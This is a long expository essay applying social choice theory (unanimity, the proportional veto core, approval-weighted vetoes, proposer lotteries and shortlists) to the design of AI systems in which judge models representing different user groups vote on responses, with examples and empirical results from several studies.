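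A unanimity rule needn't block every project that hurts somebody, because the winners can pay the losers. For example, if a factory's neighbours pay a tax that covers its costs of reducing smoke, everyone can gain.

Buchanan and Tullock don't recommend unanimity for every decision, because bargaining takes time and effort. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they write that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of deciding mattered. People who don't yet know which side of future disputes they will be on would weigh that effort against the risk of being outvoted. They might then agree unanimously to settle many questions by a smaller majority.

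The payment step is the hardest to apply to AI. In the bargaining game described earlier, a transfer of ten points from the proposer's group would have made even the proposer's favourite plan better than the fallback for everyone. Groups that share a written response have no points to transfer. They could trade paragraphs, or give way on one topic to get their way on another, but only if the system lets them bargain over several things at once. Without some kind of payment, a unanimity rule will block many changes that Buchanan and Tullock would expect to pass.

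Brian Barry and Douglas Rae replied that unanimity favours the status quo. Rae, in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), criticises the ideal of consent in liberal thought from John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock. A rule that favours the status quo also favours the people who like it more than others do.

Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, argue that critics have treated two separate complaints as one. The first is that the rule treats options unequally. Suppose a change needs a two-thirds majority, and three of five voters want it. The status quo stays. If all five voters switch sides, three now prefer the status quo and it still stays, whereas a rule that treated the options equally would reverse the result. The second complaint is that the rule treats people unequally, because a minority that likes the status quo can impose it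 on everyone else.

Munger and Vanberg reply that anyone who rejects this privilege needs another way to judge whether the status quo, or a change to it, is legitimate. Buchanan doubted there was any standard other than agreement.

That reply is weaker for AI systems than for countries. A country inherits its status quo, but an AI system's designer chooses the default, and so imposes a standard that the groups didn't agree to. Requiring the groups to agree on a default doesn't solve the problem, because they would need another default in case they failed to agree. Buchanan and Tullock's idea of choosing rules before people know their own positions is more promising. A group that is cautious about fasting may be permissive about politics. If the groups had to choose one default for a hundred topics at once, each would have to consider both the topics where it wants an answer and those where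 it would prefer a refusal.

### Vetoes over coercive laws

Gaus (2010), in *Coercion, Ownership, and the Redistributive State*, starts from the principle that coercive laws must be justified to every member of the public. This gives each reasonable person something like a veto, based on the reasons they have rather than votes they cast. Lister (2011), in *Does Public Reason Undermine Social Justice?*, reproduces Gaus's example, in which four citizens rank four possible laws, A to D, against having no law.

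| Rank | Alf | Betty | Charlie | Doris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | C | D | B | B |
| 4 | No law | No law | D | No law |
| 5 | D | C | No law | C |

Alf rules out D, and Betty and Doris rule out C. Everyone prefers both A and B to having no law, so a democratic vote can legitimately choose either. In Tsebelis's terms, A and B are the winset when the default is no law.

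Gaus argues that many liberal systems can pass this test, though socialism can't, and that overall the test tilts towards classical liberalism, which favours strong property rights and limited government. Every law involves coercion, and someone who counts coercion heavily against a law will consider more laws worse than no law. In *On Two Critics of Justificatory Liberalism* (2010), Gaus denies that this commits anyone to libertarianism, but accepts that it allows less authority than many people would like.

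Lister replies that the result depends on how we divide up the choices. Suppose everyone prefers having property rights to having none, but some reasonable people object to redistributive taxes. If we consider the two policies separately, property rights pass and redistribution fails. If we consider them together, the options are property rights with redistribution, property rights without it, and neither. Everyone prefers the first two options to the third, so a democratic vote may choose redistribution. The result changes because the default is now no property rights, rather than property rights without redistribution.

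This method can justify too much. A state could bundle property rights with subsidies for high culture, and the bundle would pass only because nobody wants to lose property rights. But judging every small increase in coercion separately has the opposite problem, because it gives the most libertarian of the reasonable citizens nearly dictatorial power. Some people also can't judge the parts separately, because they may accept property rights only if the state also helps the poor.

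Designers of AI systems face the same choice. When the judges in the fasting example compare a whole response with a refusal, the 0.3 group accepts anything up to 0.6. If the system instead adds a little detail at a time and every addition needs unanimous approval, the 0.3 group accepts additions until the response reaches 0.3, then blocks the rest. The user gets 0.3 whoever proposes. Letting judges veto individual paragraphs can therefore give the most cautious group much more power than letting them veto only the whole response.

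Lister's own solution is to apply the veto to reasons instead of laws. According to a review of his book *Public Reason and Political Community* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the state ignores any reason that reasonable people can't all accept, but may still pass the law on other grounds. The review objects that this allows the state to coerce people who think the shared reasons count against the law. It also excludes the reasons that matter most to many religious citizens. In an AI system, judges would strike out grounds for a response instead of the response itself. Whoever weighed the remaining grounds would then hold much of the power.

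Lister is right that the tilt depends on the default. With the same groups and vetoes, a default at 0 favours caution in the fasting example, and a default at 1.5 favours detail. Gaus defends "no law" as the default because, he argues, coercion needs a justification and leaving people free doesn't. But a chatbot doesn't coerce anyone by answering a question, and a refusal doesn't make the user any freer. His argument therefore doesn't support refusal as the default for an AI system.

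### What consensus looks like after 30 years

At their meetings, the Antarctic Treaty's members adopt a measure only if no state entitled to vote blocks it. van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model a similar rule, under which each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. A veto has drawbacks, such as taking an unpopular public position and putting future cooperation at risk, so members sometimes let through proposals they dislike. In the paper's numerical example, a member that dislikes a proposal by 1 unit stands aside. It vetoes only if its dislike is greater than 1.25 units, and this threshold is higher if it also values future cooperation.

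As in the fasting example, the group can adopt only what its least willing member will accept, whether one member objects or several do. A proposal can also pass without anyone actively supporting it, so a record of agreement can hide opposition.

An AI judge doesn't automatically face these drawbacks. But a judge instructed to avoid needless refusals may let through responses that its group likes less than the default. A log of yes and no votes wouldn't show this, but the designer could ask each judge to report whether it supports a response or only tolerates it.

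Van Elteren and Kleshnina also classified 366 papers submitted to the treaty meetings since 1991 that proposed revising an existing arrangement or creating a new one. The meetings adopted 80% of the revisions (220 of 276) at the session where members submitted them, compared with 38% of the proposals for new arrangements. The gap was 28 percentage points (95% interval 17 to 41) after adjustment for the period, the route onto the agenda and whether the proposal concerned a particular site.

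Delay explains part of the gap between revisions and new proposals. Among proposals with enough follow-up, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals led to an adopted measure within two meetings. Over that period, the adjusted gap was 10 percentage points, and two other ways of coding the data gave smaller gaps that could be zero.

The difference in defaults is one possible explanation. If a revision fails, the old arrangement usually stays in force, and the revision may only slightly change something the members have already accepted. If a new proposal fails, there is no new measure, which suits any member that never wanted one. In 2022, one member of the treaty's environmental committee blocked special protection for emperor penguins that all the others supported. In 2025, China still opposed that protection but co-proposed a revised plan for a single penguin colony, and the plan passed.

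The data don't prove this explanation. The treaty requires regular reviews of many site plans, only proposals that have already passed once can come up for revision, and the researchers had looked at the records before they chose the comparison. But if the explanation is right, a panel that writes an AI system's policies by consensus will find it easier to update its rules on old topics than to adopt rules on new ones. On a new topic, the default is whatever the system does without a rule, and one judge that prefers this default can keep it by vetoing every proposed rule.

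Frequent agreement doesn't show that such an arrangement is stable, either. Van Elteren and Kleshnina simulated pairs of simple learning programs that took turns making proposals. In one setting, the pairs agreed in 95% of the final rounds, but only 0.3% of pairs had learned stable strategies, meaning that neither program could do better by changing its own. Most of the flaws were in how the programs acted in situations they had rarely met in training, especially after a dispute. With more optimistic starting values, agreement fell to 77%, but the share of pairs with stable strategies rose to almost 40%.

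## Limiting how much each judge can block

Suppose three judges rank four responses. Judges 1 and 2 agree completely, and judge 3 has the opposite ranking.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | a | b | c | d |
| Judge 3 | d | c | b | a |

Majority rule picks *a*, which judge 3 likes least. If each judge may block its bottom two responses, judges 1 and 2 block *c* and *d*, judge 3 blocks *a* and *b*, and nothing passes. But if the judges take turns striking one response each, *b* survives. Judge 3 strikes *a*, one of the other two strikes *d*, and the other strikes *c* because *d* is already gone. The result is the same whatever order they act in.

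The judges now compare each response only with the others on the list, not with the default. Since one response always remains, the system doesn't need a default. The designer can still put a refusal on the list, but any judge can strike it.

### The proportional veto core

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) traces the idea to a procedure that Dennis Mueller published in 1978. The list of options contains one proposal from each voter, plus the status quo. The voters then take turns striking the option they like least. There is one more option than voters, so exactly one remains, and nobody gets their worst outcome.

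Hervé Moulin extended this in 1981 to groups of voters and to lists of any length. His principle is that x% of the voters should be able to veto x% of the options. Formally, take *n* judges and *m* responses. A coalition *T* blocks a response *x* if there is a set *B* of responses that every member of *T* prefers to *x*, and

|*B*|/*m* > 1 − |*T*|/*n*

The *proportional veto core* is the set of responses that no coalition of judges blocks. A coalition blocks a response *x* if all its members prefer every response in some set *B* to *x*, and the responses outside *B* are a smaller share of the list than the coalition is of the panel. With veto power proportional to its size, the coalition could strike every response outside *B*, leaving only responses it prefers to *x*.

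In the example, no coalition blocks *b*:

- Judge 1 or 2 alone prefers only *a* to *b*. That is 1/4 of the list, and a single judge needs more than 2/3.
- Judge 3 alone prefers *c* and *d*, which is 1/2, and also needs more than 2/3.
- Judges 1 and 2 together prefer *a*, which is 1/4, and a pair needs more than 1/3.
- Judge 3 and either of the others have no response that they both prefer to *b*.

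Judge 3 blocks *a* by itself, because it prefers 3/4 of the list to *a*. Judges 1 and 2 together block *c*, and either of them alone blocks *d*. The core therefore contains only *b*.

Moulin proved that the veto core of a finite list of responses is never empty. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) notes that, with *n* voters and *m* responses, the core also never contains a response that more than *n*/*m* voters rank last. If groups of the same size must have the same power, giving them any more blocking power removes the guarantee that at least one response survives.

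When the number of responses isn't one more than the number of judges, the designer can let judges strike fractions of a response. A response is in the core exactly when some order of vetoes would select it, according to *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023). The winner can depend on the order of vetoes. In the fasting case, suppose the four groups propose their ideals of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, and the fifth option is a refusal at 0.

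| Order of strikes | What each group strikes, in turn | Survivor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0, the refusal, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | The refusal, 0.3, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5 |

Ianovski and Kondratev remove this effect with *veto by consumption*. Each voter wears down their least favourite remaining option at the same speed, then moves on to their next worst when that option is used up. In the fasting case this selects 0.5. The result doesn't depend on who goes first, so the procedure can pass the role-swap test if the list stays the same.

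Strikes can still fail the default test by leaving a group worse off than a refusal would. With unlimited vetoes, this never happened to the group whose ideal is 0.3. If strikes produce 0.8, that group ends up 0.5 from its ideal, while a refusal would have left it only 0.3 away.

Judges can also manipulate the strikes. Suppose two judges both think *z* is the worst of three responses, but the first prefers *x* to *y* and the second prefers *y* to *x*. If the first judge honestly strikes *z*, the second strikes *x* and gets *y*. If the first strikes *y* instead, the second has to use its only strike on *z*, and *x* wins.

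### What the majority gives up

Ianovski and Kondratev give an example in which 60 people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c*, and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Majority rule picks *a*. The core contains only *b*, because the 40 can block *a* if they prefer more than 60% of the options to it, and they prefer two of the three. They think the better choice depends on what the options are. If the options are presidential candidates, *a* is better, because a president whom 60% oppose would struggle to govern. If they are meeting times, *b* is better, because the hall would be half empty with *a*.

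*Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) points out that under the core, any simple majority can veto half the options, which isn't enough to guarantee that its favourite wins. With four responses, a group needs more than three quarters of the votes to be sure of vetoing all but its favourite.

This protection can lead to a worse choice for the group as a whole. If people and responses are points on a map, each response can be scored by adding up everyone's distance from it, with lower totals being better. A rule that uses only rankings will sometimes choose a response with a larger total than the best one available. Rossi (2026) compares the worst cases in *Regularizing the Veto Core*. Without using chance, no such rule can guarantee a total below three times the best possible one. For the proportional veto core, the worst case is 2*m* − 1 times the best total, where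 *m* is the number of responses, so it is 7 times with four responses and 199 times with a hundred.

A designer can reduce the worst case to 3 by making popular responses harder to strike. In the *plurality veto core*, each response's weight is its share of first-choice votes instead of an equal share. In the opening example, *a* has a weight of 2/3, *d* has 1/3, and *b* and *c* have none. Judges 1 and 2 can now block *b* because they prefer *a*, so *a* wins again. Other versions weight each response by how many judges rank it in their top two or three, which gives results between these extremes.

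The plurality version can declare a tie between two responses even when everyone prefers the same one. Rossi fixes this by adding a tiny weight to every response, and proves that a small enough weight doesn't make the worst case worse.

### When the list is endless

A language model can write endless variations of a response, so there is no natural list to divide up. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, replace the list with a generator that produces each text with some probability. A set of texts then counts for the probability that the generator produces something in it. A coalition *T* blocks a text if all its members prefer to it a set of texts with a total probability above

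1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε

The small margin ε makes blocking slightly harder. Without it, the core can be empty. For example, if everyone always prefers the next text in an endless series, they will block every text. With any positive ε, the texts in the core have a total probability of at least ε.

The procedure for finding one of them is simple:

1. Draw a large number of texts from the generator.
2. Pick a person at random and remove the remaining text that this person likes least.
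3. Repeat until one text is left.

The number of draws doesn't depend on how many people there are, but it grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the margin ε about quadruples it. By the paper's formula, a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success require about 10,800 texts and almost as many questions to voters. Thirty texts would very probably include a suitable one, but identifying it takes far more. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

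A company could do this for a policy that applies to millions of conversations, but probably not for each request. The experiments suggest that much smaller samples can be enough. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 invented people, writing one statement and ranking all 100 statements as each person. They gave a voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then checked its choice against the full set. They measured the *critical ε*, the smallest margin at which no coalition could block the chosen statement. A value of 0.01 means that a coalition could block it with one percentage point of the voters to spare.

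| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Written by a model that saw the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.0095 |
| Written by a model that saw only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0080 | 0.0200 |
| Picked at random | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |
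| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |

The Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups, uses the Schulze method, which is based on majority votes between pairs of options. Plurality, which picks the statement with the most first-choice votes, did worse than picking at random on all six topics.

On abortion, Schulze's average was about ten times that of veto by consumption, but even there it was only about one percentage point higher. The comparison also favours veto by consumption because that method aims directly at the core. A sample of 20 can be enough to find a statement that hardly anyone could block, at least among simulated voters, but we can't tell from this comparison whether real people would prefer that statement.

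The model-written statements did better than Schulze's choices on abortion. On policing, only those written with the rankings did better, and on the other four topics all of them did worse. When all the voters were conservatives, most of the model-written statements did much worse on abortion. The statement written from the topic alone had an average critical ε of 0.28. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced this to 0.11, while veto by consumption stayed at 0.001. A model asked for a statement of common ground may produce one that suits a different population from the one it is supposed to serve.

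### Whoever writes the list has power too

Suppose half the judges prefer statement X and half prefer statement Y, and the generator writes X 55% of the time and Y 45% of the time. The supporters of X prefer 55% of the texts to Y. If ε is below 0.05, that exceeds the 50% + ε they need to block Y. The supporters of Y prefer only 45% of the texts to X, so they can't block X. X wins although the judges are evenly divided.

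The generator can even override a majority of judges. If 60% of the judges prefer X but the generator writes Y more than 60% of the time, the other 40% can block X when ε is small enough, and Y wins.

Short lists have the same weakness. In the opening example, a proposer can make *a* win by adding two reworded copies of it, for a total of six responses. Judges 1 and 2 together can then strike *b*, *c* and *d*, while judge 3 can strike only one of the three versions of *a*, so some version of *a* wins instead of *b*.

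Chooi and colleagues treat this dependence on the generator as useful, provided that the generator is broadly acceptable to the voters. Suppose it writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method would choose the insult, but the core wouldn't, because even a minority of 2% prefers 99% of the texts to the insult. For the generator, Chooi and colleagues suggest a model from before the training that shapes its political views, a model tuned for the purpose, or one that answers as a randomly chosen voter. In the last case, each group's share of the drafts roughly matches its share of the population.

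Limiting how much each judge can block doesn't help a minority if nobody writes a compromise. If 60% want X, 40% want Y and the drafts are split the same way, X wins outright.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) needs no generator because it applies the core to complete policies for an AI agent, where a policy fixes how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a geometric shape, so a coalition's power can be defined as a share of that shape's volume. Prose has no such shape, and weighting every possible text equally could put most of the weight on texts that nobody wants.

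A rule that compared responses two at a time, ignoring the rest of the list, would avoid this problem but bring back personal vetoes. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, studied rules of this kind that never produce cycles, respect unanimous preferences and work for any rankings. They proved that if there are more options than people, somebody must have a veto over at least a certain number of the pairs.

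The core can also leave the proposer some choice. In simulations with random rankings, Ianovski and Kondratev found that it contained an average of 35% of the options with three voters and four options, and 73% with 100 voters and 100 options. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the text in the core with the best average ranking, which takes that choice away from the proposer.

### Responses that nobody approves

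Rankings don't show whether a judge finds a response acceptable. Suppose three judges each approve two of four responses.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | b (approved) | c (approved) | d | a |
| Judge 2 | c (approved) | a (approved) | d | b |
| Judge 3 | a (approved) | b (approved) | d | c |

Each of the three judges vetoes its last choice, which leaves *d*. *d* is the only response in the core, even though no judge approves it and two of the three approve each of the other responses.

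Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, use a larger version of this example to argue that blocking rules need information about approval. Their rules determine which options society should accept, rather than which one should win. The final choice among the accepted options is made separately. In an AI system, such a rule could set the limits within which a proposer can choose. The rule may accept any number of responses, including all or none.

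The simplest such rule is an *approval threshold*, which accepts a response if at least a fixed share of people approve it. Anyone can see why a response failed, and whether it passes doesn't depend on the other responses on the list. But with a threshold of 50%, a 51% majority can accept a response that the other 49% all consider the worst option.

The *disapproval veto core* keeps Moulin's inequality and adds that nobody may help block a response they approve. A coalition can therefore block a response only if its members all find it unacceptable and agree that enough other responses are better. This rule protects minorities but doesn't require an accepted response to have any support. It still accepts *d* in the example, because the extra condition only makes blocking harder.

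To combine the two aims, Dong and colleagues describe the core as a game with *veto budgets*. The options have a total weight of 1, and each of the *n* people has a budget of just under 1/*n*. A coalition can pool its budgets to exclude options it dislikes, as long as their total weight fits within the pooled budget. With three judges and four responses, each response has a weight of 1/4 and each judge has a budget of slightly less than 1/3, so each judge can exclude one response.

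A designer can then change the budgets. If everyone's budget doubles, any majority can afford to exclude the whole list, so a response needs the approval of at least half the people to survive. But this also doubles the power of every small group. The *approval-weighted veto core* increases the power of large groups more than that of small ones. If *s* people approve a response, a coalition *T* that disapproves of it blocks it when

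|*T*|/*s* > 1 − |*B*|/*m*

The only change from Moulin's inequality is dividing the coalition's size by the number of people who approve the response instead of the total number of people. A response that nobody approves is always blocked. The table shows what share of the options a group can exclude whatever everyone else does.

| Group's share of the people | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted core | Doubled budgets |
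|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Doubled budgets can also turn a blocked response into an accepted one when more people who disapprove of it join the vote, because the existing coalition against it becomes a smaller share of the total. The approval-weighted core avoids this because people who disapprove don't count towards *s*.

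In the example with three judges, the approval-weighted core rejects all four responses. The designer is then back to choosing a default.

### How the rules did on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on 319 prompts from CoVal, the OpenAI project behind the Senegal example. For each prompt, people ranked four AI responses and could flag any as unacceptable. The comparison also used nine political surveys, 600 artificial elections, 60 elections on who should receive a kidney, and 60 on how self-driving cars should behave. The researchers calculated the votes in the kidney and car elections from people's stated or inferred priorities.

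The disapproval veto core often accepted unpopular options. In 52 of the CoVal cases, and in every political, kidney and self-driving case, it accepted at least one option that fewer than half the voters approved. The majority threshold had the opposite fault. In 50 of the CoVal cases and 37 of the kidney cases, it accepted an option that a minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core.

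The approval-weighted core never did either. The proofs already guarantee this, so the data are useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail. The core also protected minorities better than the majority threshold did, while accepting about as many options.

For 175 of the CoVal prompts, at least one response had everyone's approval. In most of those cases, all three rules also accepted a response that somebody had flagged. Dong and colleagues therefore propose adding a filter that keeps only the unanimously approved responses when there are any. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid offence, but it can leave the proposer with very little choice. On the kidney data, it often left a single option.

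In the CoVal data, a person was counted as approving any response they hadn't flagged, and Dong and colleagues left out prompts for which nobody flagged a response. The figures therefore describe only disputed prompts, and people may have merely tolerated some responses they were counted as approving.

### Small groups and scattered objections

Proportional power can leave a small group with no protection. If the list has four responses, a group needs more than a quarter of the total weight to strike one. In the opening example, suppose judge 3 represents 10% of the people and the other two represent 45% each. Under proportional power, judge 3 can't block *a*, and *a* wins. With a list of 100 responses, judge 3's group could strike nine, but that is little help if 30 of the responses would harm the group and nobody else objects to them.

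A group can also lose its power to block a response when its members disagree about which responses are worse. In *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) state the core's condition using a set that contains the response and everything at least one coalition member ranks below it. The coalition can block only if this set is a smaller share of the list than the coalition is of the voters. Suppose 30 of 100 people object to one of ten drafts, and all of them rank it second to last. If they agree on which draft is worst, the set has two drafts and they can block. If half of them rank one draft last and half rank another last, the set has three drafts and they can't. When AI judges do the ranking, random errors could enlarge the set in the same way and prevent a coalition from blocking.

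One remedy is to allocate each group's power across a series of decisions instead of one decision at a time. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) studies a system in which each voter has the same number of votes to spend over a series of yes-or-no decisions. A minority that would lose every separate vote can save its votes and win on the issues it cares about most. On a panel that writes an AI system's policies, the religious-context group could let rules about fasting pass and spend its votes on rules about religion. Its judge would have to know how much the group cares about each topic, which is harder than ranking drafts on one topic.

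When the panel adopts several rules that apply to everyone, a group may care more about avoiding too many rules it dislikes than about getting its favourites. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends the core to such cases. Suppose a panel must adopt two of five rules, and more than half its members rank rules A and B above rules C and D. That majority is large enough to exclude at least one of C and D. The panel can meet the extended core's standard by choosing one rule from the ordinary core, removing it from the list and repeating.

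### When one judge should be able to block everything

Neither remedy is enough when a single bad response could do severe harm. People who take insulin are a small share of users, but a fasting plan that ignores insulin could kill some of them. A judge that represents them should be able to reject every draft that leaves out the danger, even if most drafts do. The same applies to rights, so one person's objection should be enough to block a response that would reveal their home address, however many others want the information.

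In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) favour majority rule with an added veto instead of a requirement that everyone agree. Voting "no" and vetoing are separate acts under this rule, so a judge that merely doubts a draft can vote against it without vetoing it, and keep the veto for drafts that its group couldn't accept.

To keep such a veto narrow, the designer can list in advance the matters it covers, such as dangerous drug interactions or private addresses. The judge would have to name the matter and quote the passage at fault, and a separate check would confirm that the passage falls under that matter. Drafts that survive these vetoes then go through the ordinary strikes. The list needs to be specific, because a veto over "anything harmful" would cover nearly every disputed response and bring back the deadlocks that limited strikes avoid.

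Vetoes over separate matters can still conflict. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if two people each have the final say over some matter of their own, they can end up with an outcome that everyone likes less than another one. *Rights and Consent* (Ju, 2004) proposes weaker rights that a person can exercise only with a certain amount of consent from others. *Individual Powers and Social Consent* (Ju, 2005) identifies which voting rules work this way when each issue belongs to a particular person.

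An AI system could require a judge to get one other judge's support before vetoing a proposal, even on a matter assigned to that judge. This would stop some mistaken vetoes, but it would also weaken protection for a group when the other judges don't recognise a danger to it. For severe harm, it would be safer to require agreement only that the matter is on the list of those the judge may veto, and to let the group's own judge decide whether to block the proposal.

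## Sharing out the power to propose

Even when no judge can strike more than its share, one model may write every proposal the judges see. What it tends to write can then decide the outcome, as when support was evenly split between two statements and the result depended on how often the generator produced each one. A designer can reduce this influence by letting more groups propose or by changing what a proposer must submit.

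### Choosing the proposer by lot

The simplest change is to let chance pick which group's model proposes. The chances don't have to be equal, and they can matter more than the votes. Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proves that whoever sets them can produce any distribution of power, under these conditions:

- The members divide a fixed sum, each cares only about its own share, and all get nothing if they never agree.
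- In each round, chance picks one member to propose, with probabilities that stay the same from round to round.
- Adding supporters to a winning side never makes it lose. Majority rule, unanimity, weighted votes and vetoes all qualify.

For any target division of the sum, some set of probabilities of being chosen to propose gives an equilibrium in which every member expects exactly its target share, even if the members differ in how much they mind delay.

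To vote for a proposal, a member must be offered at least their target share times their discount factor. Each proposer offers these amounts to the winning set of members who require the least in total and keeps the rest, so we know what everybody would get from each proposer. We then need probabilities of proposing that make each member's average share equal their target. Kalandrakis considers a rule that raises the probability for any member whose average falls short, and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that there is some set of probabilities that the rule leaves unchanged. With those probabilities nobody falls short, and since the shares add up to the whole sum, nobody gets too much either.

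In the earlier three-member committee, the only veto holder expected 0.73 of the sum when all three were equally likely to propose and δ was 0.9. Suppose the designer wants everyone to expect a third. Each vote then costs 0.3, so the veto holder gets 0.7 when it proposes and 0.3 when it doesn't. If it proposes with probability *p*, the designer needs

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = ⅓

which gives *p* = 1/12. The other two members share the remaining chances equally. Kalandrakis has a more extreme example, in which one member can pass anything alone and the other two have votes that never matter. If the dictator proposes only about 3% of the time, it can expect a ninth of the sum, while each of the others expects four ninths.

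In the simplest case, every member has a veto and all discount delay by the same factor δ. A member that proposes with probability *p* then expects a share *v* = *p*(1 − δ) + δ*v*, so its expected share equals its probability of proposing (*v* = *p*). In this model, a designer can give each group influence in proportion to its population by setting its generator's probability of proposing in the same proportion.

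Voting rights affect the division of power less than proposal rights do. If two impatient members are equally likely to propose, no voting rule can give one of them everything. But Kalandrakis stresses that votes still matter when the proposal probabilities are fixed, and the theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria with different shares.

The result also depends on having a sum to divide. In the fasting example, where every group has a veto and a failed offer means a refusal, the four groups would propose 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Because the vetoes keep proposals within this range, no weighting can bring the average above 0.6, and the group whose ideal is 1.0 always ends up at least 0.4 away from it.

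A lottery over proposers also makes the system inconsistent, since two users with the same question may get 0.3 and 0.6. As in the earlier example, a second round with a fresh draw could fix this if no one loses anything by waiting, because only the weighted average of the four proposals can then pass in the first round. That average is 0.5 if each group is equally likely to propose, and 0.46 if the 0.3 group proposes 40% of the time and the others 20% each. Every user would then get the same answer, if the judges can do this calculation.

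Taking turns in a fixed order is more predictable but easier to exploit. If the 0.3 group knows it will propose last and faces no penalty for waiting, its judge can veto everything above 0.3 until then.

### Making the proposer offer a shortlist

A proposer loses some of its power if it has to submit several responses and let a judge pick one. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) studies appointments that work this way. In the sixth century, the clergy and leading citizens in some Eastern European countries chose three names, and the archbishop picked one of them as bishop. Brazil's president has appointed the heads of federal universities from lists of three.

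Suppose a proposer ranks five responses *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and the judge ranks them in the opposite order.

| Length of the list | Proposer's best list | What the judge picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a*, the proposer's favourite |
| 2 | *a*, *b* | *b* |
| 3 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *c*, the middle response |
| 4 | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | *d* |
| 5 | All five | *e*, the judge's favourite |

Each extra place on the list moves the result one step towards what the judge prefers. The judge must pick something from the list, so this version needs no default. If the judge may reject the whole list, the default is in effect an extra item on every list.

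When both sides agree that some responses are bad, the proposer can benefit from padding the list with them. In an example from Barberà and Coelho, the proposer ranks four options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and the chooser ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, *d*. If the list must have two options, the proposer submits *a* and *d*, and the chooser picks *a* because both sides rank *d* last. Without *d*, the proposer would have to include *b* or *c*, and the best result it could get would be *b*.

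The chooser can resist by threatening to pick *d* from such a list, but the threat works only if it is credible. A designer could build the threat into a judge model's instructions, but users would get the worst response whenever the judge had to carry it out. Letting the judge strike responses before the proposer picks would be safer. If the judge has one strike, it removes *a* and the proposer picks *b*. If it has two, it removes *a* and *b* and gets *c*, the response it ranks highest.

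A language model can also submit three wordings of its favourite option, so that the list has only one real option. The same tactic got around limited strikes. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because language models tend to produce clusters of similar responses, as Freedman (2026) notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting for the panel described earlier, in which each reward model is fitted to one person's preferences, because adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the winner. Chooi and colleagues caution that this protection covers only exact clones, which every voter treats alike. A voting rule also can't supply the alternatives that the copies displaced, so a shortlist needs a separate check that its entries differ in substance.

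Several groups can write the list together, but the voting rule determines whether a minority gets a place on it. Suppose 100 people choose a list of three, and 51 of them want different names from the other 49. If everyone has three votes, the 51 can fill the whole list. If everyone has one vote, the 49 can secure a place by all voting for the same name.

### The arbitrator experiments

Companies and unions often have to agree on an arbitrator to settle a dispute. Many agencies send both sides the same list of candidates. Each side strikes just under half of them and ranks the rest, and the candidate with the best combined rank among those neither side struck becomes the arbitrator. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight compared this method, called veto-rank, with a shortlist method, in which one side picks just over half the candidates and the other side chooses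 one of them.

If both sides look ahead when using the shortlist, no other name would suit both better than the one chosen, and neither side gets a name it ranks below the middle of its own list. The same is true of veto-rank when both sides are honest, but they often have reason not to be. For instance, a side that expects its opponent to strike an unqualified arbitrator can save its own strike for the opponent's favourite.

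The researchers tested both methods on 158 students at New York University; 70 used veto-rank and 88 used the shortlist. Pairs chose among five options, each worth between nothing and $1 to each player. Everyone played 40 rounds with changing partners, ten rounds for each of four sets of preferences. The table shows how often the result lacked at least one of the two properties.

| The two players' preferences | Veto-rank | Shortlist |
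|---|---|---|
| Exactly opposed | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only over their top two options | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed over their top three, with the same second choice | 12% | 11% |
| Partly overlapping in other ways | 21% | 10% |

The difference was statistically significant in every case except the third. Only 26% to 50% of players were honest under veto-rank, depending on the preferences. The shortlist's advantage in earnings was small, though. In the three cases where both players could gain, it raised a pair's combined earnings by three to five cents, from totals between $1.26 and $1.67.

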